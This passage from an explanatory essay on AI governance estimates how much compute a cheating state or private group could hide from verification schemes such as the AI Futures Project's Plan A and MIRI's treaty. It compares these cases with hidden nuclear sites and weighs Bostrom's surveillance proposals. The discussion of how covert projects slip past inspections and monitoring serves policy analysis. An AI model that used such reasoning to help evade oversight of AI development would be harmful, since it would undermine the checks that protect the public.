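Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. They treat satellite pictures and public information only as supplements. Governments would need little preparation to set up the three layers that rely on people, but cheats could probably get round the three technical layers until engineers make a lot more progress. Their working paper draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and it had not been formally peer reviewed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025)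 also found workable approaches and serious barriers, though Miles Brundage was on both teams.

If each of the six layers had an independent 20% chance of finding a project within a year, the project would have a 26% chance of escaping detection that year. A hidden site would probably have a better chance, because inspectors can't attach a tap or a meter to chips they haven't found, and built-in security features help only if the hidden chips have them. With only the other three layers, the chance of escape would be 51%. Those three aren't fully independent, since a team so loyal that nobody reports it will probably also keep quiet in interviews. Intelligence agencies are the most likely to find such a team, because they can intercept messages without anyone's cooperation.

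If a company is hiding a model inside a known data centre, inspectors know where the chips are, so taps and sensors could reveal the work even if no employee mentioned it.

### How much could China hide?

The most detailed estimate of what a cheating state might get away with comes from the AI Futures Project. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July that the group was proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario called "Plan A" but does not predict that it will happen. Under Plan A, the United States and China agree to control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and put nearly all of them in data centres that both countries can monitor.

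The team considered a case in which China began diverting chips a year before the deal. If both the diversion and the American search were competent, China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation".

Other figures from the same work measure different things, so they can look inconsistent with this range. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The untracked 1.5% is close to the top of the range, so it is a fairly bad case for the searchers.

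In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The hidden Chinese project in one branch of the story has about 500,000, or 0.25% of the total. One reader quoted 1.5 million, or 0.75%, as the median estimate, and a member of the team explained that this is the figure before any allowance for detection.

Alexander also writes that the United States could be confident of finding at least 98.5% of China's chips, but that doesn't follow from a percentage of the world's compute. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 9% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If China had the same share when the deal began, hiding 1.4% of the world's compute would mean hiding about 16% of its own.

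A project with the missing 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion because it would have so little compute, according to Alexander's account of the team's calculation. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario go to AI research and development, 200 times as many as a project with 500,000 would have.

If the combined risk of discovery were 5% a year, the project would have a 60% chance of staying hidden for ten years, compared with 11% at the 20% annual risk used earlier. Its chips would also wear out. One reader thought most would break after about five years. If half failed every five years and the project couldn't replace them, 500,000 chips would fall to 125,000 by the end of the decade.

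The authors think the authorities would very likely detect a project of that size, though they are less sure of this than of their other claims. In their scenario, lie detectors and ways of monitoring AI without reading private data make everyone confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. Neither technology is ready for that use today. The authors also say that they had different intuitions about covert projects and that more research could improve the estimates considerably.

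One reason to be cautious about the Plan A range is that Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips already smuggled into China, about 3% of the world's AI compute, is more than twice the top of that range. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because under Plan A the United States would search much harder and China would have to hide the chips from foreign inspectors on its own territory. But the Plan A estimate depends on American enforcement being more competent than it has been so far.

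### Objections to the plan

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't assume the political change the policy needs. He notes that individual authors give Plan A only a 3% to 15% chance of happening. They also estimate a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. A hidden project that needed more than ten years might therefore only have to stay secret until inspections ended.

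*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the question of what governments would do with suspicious evidence. Plan A would let each country destroy much of the other's computing power if the deal broke down, but it has no procedure for settling disputes before then. In a comment, the essay's author contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which radar gives a clear sign of a missile launch, whereas the sign of a dangerous AI project might be a disputed judgement by experts who rarely agree. One of Plan A's authors replied that governments would have to deal with each case as it came, that this would still be better than the present situation, and that the team would welcome a better procedure.

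That reply leaves a gap in the detection estimate, because the 0.1% to 1.4% range counts what China could hide without leaving unambiguous evidence. The United States might have plenty of ambiguous evidence and still do nothing, as the Japanese police did with Aum. The AI Futures Project's own list of possible failures includes regulators who defer to the companies and leaders who underestimate risks because they want to succeed.

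In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader argued that researchers might publish a learning method so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, as Byrnes expects. Plan A would make this problem worse in one respect, because it requires companies to publish their AI research, which a hidden project could also read. *AI 2040* acknowledges this, and proposes getting most progress from adding chips, which a hidden project can't download, and deliberately slowing research on algorithms.

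The reader preferred to restrict publication and place Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another participant replied that both governments would then know about any breakthrough, and each could use it secretly. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would likely be enough to match a human brain. At that rate, 500,000 H100s would have the raw speed of roughly 500,000 brains, so the Plan A estimate of more than a decade depends on nobody finding software that uses the hardware nearly that well.

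A different critic thought the authors worried too much about covert projects. He preferred to dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. He thought spies would then have a better than 70% chance of uncovering a secret project, and that other countries would very likely bomb it. One of the authors answered that hiding 100,000 chips might bring a much bigger advantage in that scenario than under Plan A, because a small project could take the lead if everyone else had stopped. Under Plan A, it would be competing with lawful AI systems that had far more computing power.

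### MIRI's reply on cheating

One objection to MIRI's draft treaty is that China would sign it, start a secret project and never get caught. In its reply, MIRI treats finding a violation and punishing it as separate problems.

Governments would look for violations by watching both the chips and the researchers. One of MIRI's researchers guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, though he says nobody knows. That is 0.05% to 2.3% of the roughly 22 million in the world at the end of 2025, which covers the whole Plan A range. He expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall over time as chips fail and inspectors find more of them.

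MIRI concedes that tracking chips would not be enough to stop research. In one early study, about two-thirds of recent algorithmic advances needed less computing speed than 16 H100s provide. MIRI therefore also wants to monitor researchers. The top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and one researcher's gut estimate is that without the best 500, algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate. Tracking 500 known people would be much easier than searching a country the size of China. Governments could also place auditors inside the companies, just as American regulators keep two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant.

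The plan for researchers is less developed than the plan for chips. MIRI hasn't settled on a definition of the research it would ban, and it says AI systems able to do the research themselves would make verification harder. That is one of its main reasons for wanting an agreement soon.

The punishments would begin with diplomatic pressure and sanctions and could escalate to destroying a country's AI infrastructure. MIRI argues that leaders who believed superintelligence might kill everyone would accept intrusive inspections and would use force against a state that refused them. A 13% chance of hiding a project for three years is much less attractive if discovery would probably lead to an air strike.

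Much depends on whether leaders would be that frightened. In the AI Futures Project discussion, a participant argued that fear might not prevent cheating, because each side could still gain power from an AI slightly stronger than the treaty allowed. If both sides thought AI was very dangerous, the participant said, they would agree on a lower limit and then be tempted to exceed it. Another participant answered that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when they would gain by breaking them.

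### Hidden nuclear sites

Nuclear programmes offer some evidence of how long a state can hide a large project from rivals who are looking for it. The dates below are approximate, and the years hidden run from the start of work to public exposure or attack.

| Site | Work began | Exposed | Years hidden | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's secret enrichment plants | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | A defector, and inspections after the Gulf War |
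| Natanz, Iran | 2000 | 2002 | 2 | An exile opposition group |
| Al Kibar, Syria | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Satellite pictures, then photographs from inside |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006 | 2009 | 3 | Western intelligence |

Several checks can all miss the same programme, as happened in Iraq. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited the country's main nuclear centre, but they went only to places Iraq had declared. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were trying to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, a method the Americans had used in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned. Foreign analysts weren't expecting anyone to revive it, and export controls were designed mainly to catch other methods. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, a defector described the programme, and inspectors photographed lorries carrying the equipment away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Without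 the war, the inspectors would not have had that access.

American analysts noticed a strange building at Al Kibar in satellite pictures but couldn't tell what it was for. Then, in 2007, Israel obtained photographs taken inside, which showed a reactor under construction, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it that September.

The Iranian sites became public sooner. The exile group revealed Natanz in August 2002, but American intelligence probably already knew about it. Iran had been working on centrifuges since the mid-1980s, partly with help from the Khan network, so the programme stayed secret far longer than the site did. Western agencies had been watching Fordow for some time before the American, British and French leaders announced its discovery in September 2009. Iran had written to the IAEA a few days earlier, apparently because it had learned that the site had been discovered.

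The four projects stayed hidden for a total of about 20 years, which is one discovery for every five years of hiding, or roughly 20% a year. The agreement with the earlier examples is partly luck. Four cases are also consistent with a yearly risk of about 7% to 32%. Including sites that nobody ever found would lower the estimate. Intelligence agencies knew about some of these sites before the public did, and counting from those earlier dates would raise it.

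### What applies to a small private group?

The chances of detection by separate methods combine the same way for a private group as for a state, and in both cases the methods could share a blind spot. But the Plan A percentages don't apply to private groups, because a search that traced 98.5% of the world's AI compute could still miss hundreds of groups with 1,000 H100s each.

The estimate of more than a decade doesn't apply directly either, because it is for a project with hundreds of thousands of chips or more. A group using similar methods with only 1,000 chips would take far longer to reach superintelligence by itself. If the group had a method that needed very little compute, the estimate would not apply at all.

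The discovery rate from the nuclear cases probably overstates the chance of discovering a private group that nobody suspects. The United States and Israel had strong reasons to watch Iraq, Iran and Syria, and few other countries were likely to be hiding nuclear sites. False alarms were much less of a problem with so few suspects than they would be in a search through 10,000 businesses. Once suspected, however, a private group is in a much weaker position than a state, because police can get a warrant and search its building the same day, while the inspectors in Iraq gained access only after a war.

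Governments also can't use trade sanctions to deter a group they don't know exists. One reader asked MIRI how its treaty would stop a Latin American drug cartel, which has plenty of money and long experience of avoiding the police. A MIRI researcher agreed that this was a hard problem and said the treaty's members would try to keep chips out of the cartels' hands. He added that few people know how to develop frontier AI, and that they would face strong social pressure not to work for criminals.

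Alexander's answer relies on chips and expertise staying scarce. He thinks agreements between countries that don't trust each other would become impossible once a dangerous AI could be trained on the sort of hardware a university owns, because anyone might then be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He wants governments to get what they need from such an agreement before then, which he thinks gives them at most a few decades.

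## Would bans drive the work underground, and how much surveillance would prevent that?

Joy proposed to avoid the dangers he described in 2000 by relinquishment, or giving up research on the most dangerous technologies. Critics replied that a ban would stop only the people who obeyed it, leaving advanced AI and molecular manufacturing to secret projects. If they are right, a government might have to watch everyone to enforce a ban.

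### Leaving the work to lawbreakers

The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered Joy within months. Kurzweil (2000) argued in *Promise and Peril* that abandoning broad fields would only push them underground, where the least responsible people would have all the expertise. He saw nanotechnology as the result of miniaturisation across all of industry, with no single programme that a government could shut down. According to the Foresight Institute, he said at a Carnegie Mellon University debate that preventing the disaster Joy feared would mean stopping practically all technological development, probably under militaristic state control.

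In the Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*, Ralph Merkle says that relinquishment is "not effective at all" unless it is 100% effective, because a ban that worked on 99.99% of people would leave the technology to the remaining 0.01%.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler thought a ban in one country would let a more repressive state take the lead. He saw no natural place for a worldwide ban to draw the line, because ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as ordinary computing does to AI. Inspectors can find reactors, but he doubted they could ever rule out a breakthrough by "some hacker in a basement". He thought a country imposing a ban by force would have to conquer nuclear-armed rivals and then watch the whole world indefinitely.

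He therefore wanted the democracies to stay ahead and use their lead to build "active shields", tiny machines that would hunt dangerous replicators much as white blood cells hunt bacteria. To gain time, they would keep early experiments inside sealed laboratories that destroyed their contents if anyone broke in, and would destroy the records of how they had built the first assemblers. Drexler expected these tactics only to delay other developers. He thought only "universal policing on a totalitarian scale" could stop them indefinitely, and that this would be about as dangerous as the technology.

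### What could people still achieve underground?

A ban also takes away much of what a covert group needs. Investors and universities stop paying for the work, suppliers ask more questions, specialists move to other fields, and nobody publishes new results for the group to copy. Any laboratory that still has the equipment becomes easier to notice, since there are fewer lawful ones to hide among.

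Merkle's 0.01% would support little AI development of the kind companies do now. The world had roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 0.01% of them is 2,200. A group that had all 2,200 would need about 18 years to match Grok 4's training run. If its risk of discovery were 20% a year, it would have about a 2% chance of staying hidden that long.

Research is harder to estimate, because ten times as many researchers don't make ten times as much progress. If progress grows with the amount of work raised to a power *a*, then

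slowdown = 1 ÷ (share of the work that continues)ᵃ

If 0.01% of the work continues, the slowdown is 10,000-fold when *a* is 1 and 100-fold when *a* is 0.5, a value that assumes a lot of duplicated effort. Nobody knows the right value of *a*. Even a 100-fold slowdown might not be enough if the ban came late, because an underground group would need only about eight years to finish what the open field would have finished in a month.

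Bitcoin mining continued on a large scale despite China's ban, but miners used machines that other people had designed and could immediately sell the coins they produced. A group trying to invent something has nothing to sell until it succeeds. Human reproductive cloning may be a closer comparison. Dozens of countries prohibit it, and nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. Clonaid, a company with ties to a religious movement, announced a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced evidence. The comparison is limited because few people want a clone, and a careful group might keep a successful attempt secret.

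Kurzweil and Drexler have a stronger argument about defences. Kurzweil pointed out that open work on antivirus software had largely kept up with new computer viruses. A ban that also stopped work on defences could leave everyone more exposed to the few who ignored it. Drexler's plan also depends on the leading developers being responsible and staying ahead long enough to build the shields.

The argument that bans would drive work underground is therefore weak for projects that need thousands of chips or decades of laboratory work, but much stronger for a technology that a few people could develop with ordinary equipment.

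### Bostrom's universal monitoring

Bostrom has that kind of technology in mind, and he finds the gentler remedies inadequate. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, and punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. Even halving the number of people who would destroy civilisation might cut the risk from easy weapons by only 5% or 10%. He reasons that a new weapon is about as likely to let one person kill a million people as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Halving the number of attackers would therefore save civilisation only in the narrow range of cases where all of them could destroy it but half could not.

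The remaining option is preventive policing, in which the state can intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. Bostrom illustrates the extreme version with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a device around the neck, which Bostrom gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Its cameras and microphones point in all directions. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors are watching.

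Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 a person each year, governments could monitor everyone for less than 1% of world GDP. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is an assumption about future prices, which he doesn't break down. If the software sent each person's recordings to an officer for ten minutes once a year, the system would need about 740,000 officers. Bostrom thinks it might still save money by preventing ordinary crime.

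Surveillance would have to be extremely reliable. Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million may be impossible to deter, which would be at least 8,000 people worldwide. If all of them acted and the police stopped 99.9%, at least eight would still succeed.

He says that feasibility depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are and whether officers can tell them from behaviour that should be legal. Secret AI research would be hard to detect. The cameras could read a programmer's screen, so encryption wouldn't help, but the software would have to recognise a dangerous new learning method among millions of harmless programs. The people running the monitoring system could also develop the technology themselves, unless someone else was watching them.

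### Abuse, error and permanence

Bostrom himself raises many of the objections to monitoring. Monitoring could protect dictators from rebellion, let a majority impose its beliefs on everyone and make people afraid to say anything unusual. Even an unused system would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for whoever took power next. If the chance of a bad government taking over the system were 1% a year, the chance of that happening within 50 years would be about 40%.

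Errors would also be unavoidable. Bostrom considers a policy of locking up anyone with more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city, which could imprison up to 99 innocent people for each real attacker. He thinks the public would accept roughly this ratio after losing a few cities, though perhaps not before.

OpenAI made the opposite error before a gunman killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. Months earlier, the company's monitoring had detected his posts about gun violence on ChatGPT, and it had banned his account. About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders wrongly decided that the posts didn't suggest a credible and imminent plan.

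The essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* questions whether anyone needs such a surveillance system. Like Pinker, it argues that few people want a catastrophe, and it adds that technological progress may not continue indefinitely. The rarity of such people is less reassuring if one of them could cause a catastrophe alone.

Bostrom's main reply is that a monitoring system would take years to build, while a blogger might explain how to turn a new discovery into a weapon within days of its publication. He suggests that governments could build the system early and leave most of its powers unused. Each use could require approval from several independent bodies, and officials would see only the information they needed, an arrangement he calls "structured transparency". He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a more oppressive one built in a panic. That is possible,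 but a government that builds a careful system can't bind later governments to use it carefully.

Bostrom does not claim that these replies settle the matter. He gives a reason in favour of monitoring without deciding whether it outweighs the dangers. He told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but describes what general protection would require. After a commenter complained that *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of his remedies, had overstated his position, its author conceded a similar point.

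### Narrower measures

Bostrom also suggests starting with the fields that look most dangerous. In biology, a few closely supervised companies could make DNA to order so that nobody else would need a synthesis machine. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of people who handle dangerous material, and suppliers could check their customers. Hughes (2007) proposed a worldwide regulator for genetic, molecular and information technologies, rather than giving up the technologies or imposing the moratorium on nanotechnology research that one campaign group wanted.

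| Measure | Whom it watches | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks by suppliers | Buyers of specialised goods | Stolen goods and substitutes |
| Licences and inspections | Factories, laboratories and data centres | Small hidden sites |
| Background checks | People in sensitive jobs | People outside those jobs |
| Tags for suspects only | People on a list | Anyone not yet under suspicion |
| Tags for everyone | The whole population | The people in charge, and work that nobody recognises as dangerous |

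The first four affect far fewer people than universal monitoring, but each needs a starting point, such as a scarce product, a known workplace or a name. A technology that needed only common materials and skills would provide none of these.

### Would controlling AI chips mean watching everyone?

The AI Futures Project hopes to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 with Plan A, which several critics said would create a global panopticon. In July 2026 Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that the plan's chip rules apply to an industry, not to ordinary computer users. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that trained AI would publish basic facts about their work and prove that they were running the code they claimed to be running.

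Alexander, a psychiatrist, compares this to the rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies that handle Xanax must register and pass inspections, yet a month's supply costs about $14. Most people never notice the rules, though doctors and patients face extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages. He guesses that Plan A would make the chip industry one of the most irritating in America to work in, at about the 95th percentile, up from roughly the 50th now. His first estimate was the 75th.

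He also points out that the Trump administration had already introduced some strict chip rules that January with little protest. Under those rules, chipmakers must verify their customers' identities, make sure those customers verify their own customers, and send chips to an independent laboratory for testing.

The comparison with medicines rebuts the claim that any such regulation must lead to a police state. But controlled medicines also leak onto the black market, which society can tolerate because one stolen packet harms few people. Leaks of chips are tolerable only while the missing chips are too few to train something dangerous. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a training run that took 160,000 H100s with the methods of mid-2025 would need only 16 after about eight years, or after about five years if the compute fell sixfold a year. Small runs have gained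 less from better methods than large ones, so the real decline could be slower, but regulators would eventually have to watch smaller computers or accept the risk.

Plan A leaves phones and laptops alone because one frontier training run would need such a large share of them. If factories began making far more of these devices, governments could limit sales with tradable permits or require new designs that can't train AI. Neither step would affect the devices people already own, and a training method 1,000 times as efficient would cut the number needed from hundreds of millions to hundreds of thousands.

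Alexander accepts that Plan A would take away one real freedom by banning the training of new open-weight models after 2030. Officials would enforce the ban against the companies that train these models and would not search anyone's computer for old ones. He worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban but drop the requirement that companies share their research, which would concentrate power.

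### Should research on algorithms be secret?

Efficient methods would spread more slowly if researchers couldn't publish them. Under one proposal, only people with a security clearance could learn about advanced AI research, and sharing it with anyone else would be a serious crime. Supporters think this delay would be most of the benefit. They point out that Google published the Transformer design, which let its rivals build on it.

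American law has precedents for restricting technical knowledge. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 introduced the rule that later made the Livermore physicists' bomb design secret from the moment they created it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defence agencies block a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret, but it doesn't cover inventors who never apply for a patent. In the 1970s and 1980s, government agencies tried and failed to stop the publication and use of strong encryption.

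Voluntary silence has a mixed record too. Before the Manhattan Project, Szilard persuaded some physicists not to publish work on nuclear fission, but others refused. The debate among scientists over whether to withhold research on bird flu probably drew more attention to the results. Bostrom regards censorship as a stopgap at best, but he adds that the public record might not include the most successful cases.

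How long secrecy lasts depends on how many other groups are looking for the same method. If 20 outside groups each have a 5% chance of rediscovering a method in a year, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. With two groups, the chance is about 10%. Secrecy should therefore last longer in molecular manufacturing, which has few researchers, than in AI, which has tens of thousands.

The AI Futures Project takes the opposite approach. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes open research as the main mechanism of Plan A, because governments need to see new work before they can agree on what to forbid. Openness also lets outside scientists check companies' safety claims and gives companies less reason to race for discoveries they can't keep to themselves.

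A ban on publishing would make no difference to a covert group that made the crucial discovery itself, because the group would have kept the method secret anyway.
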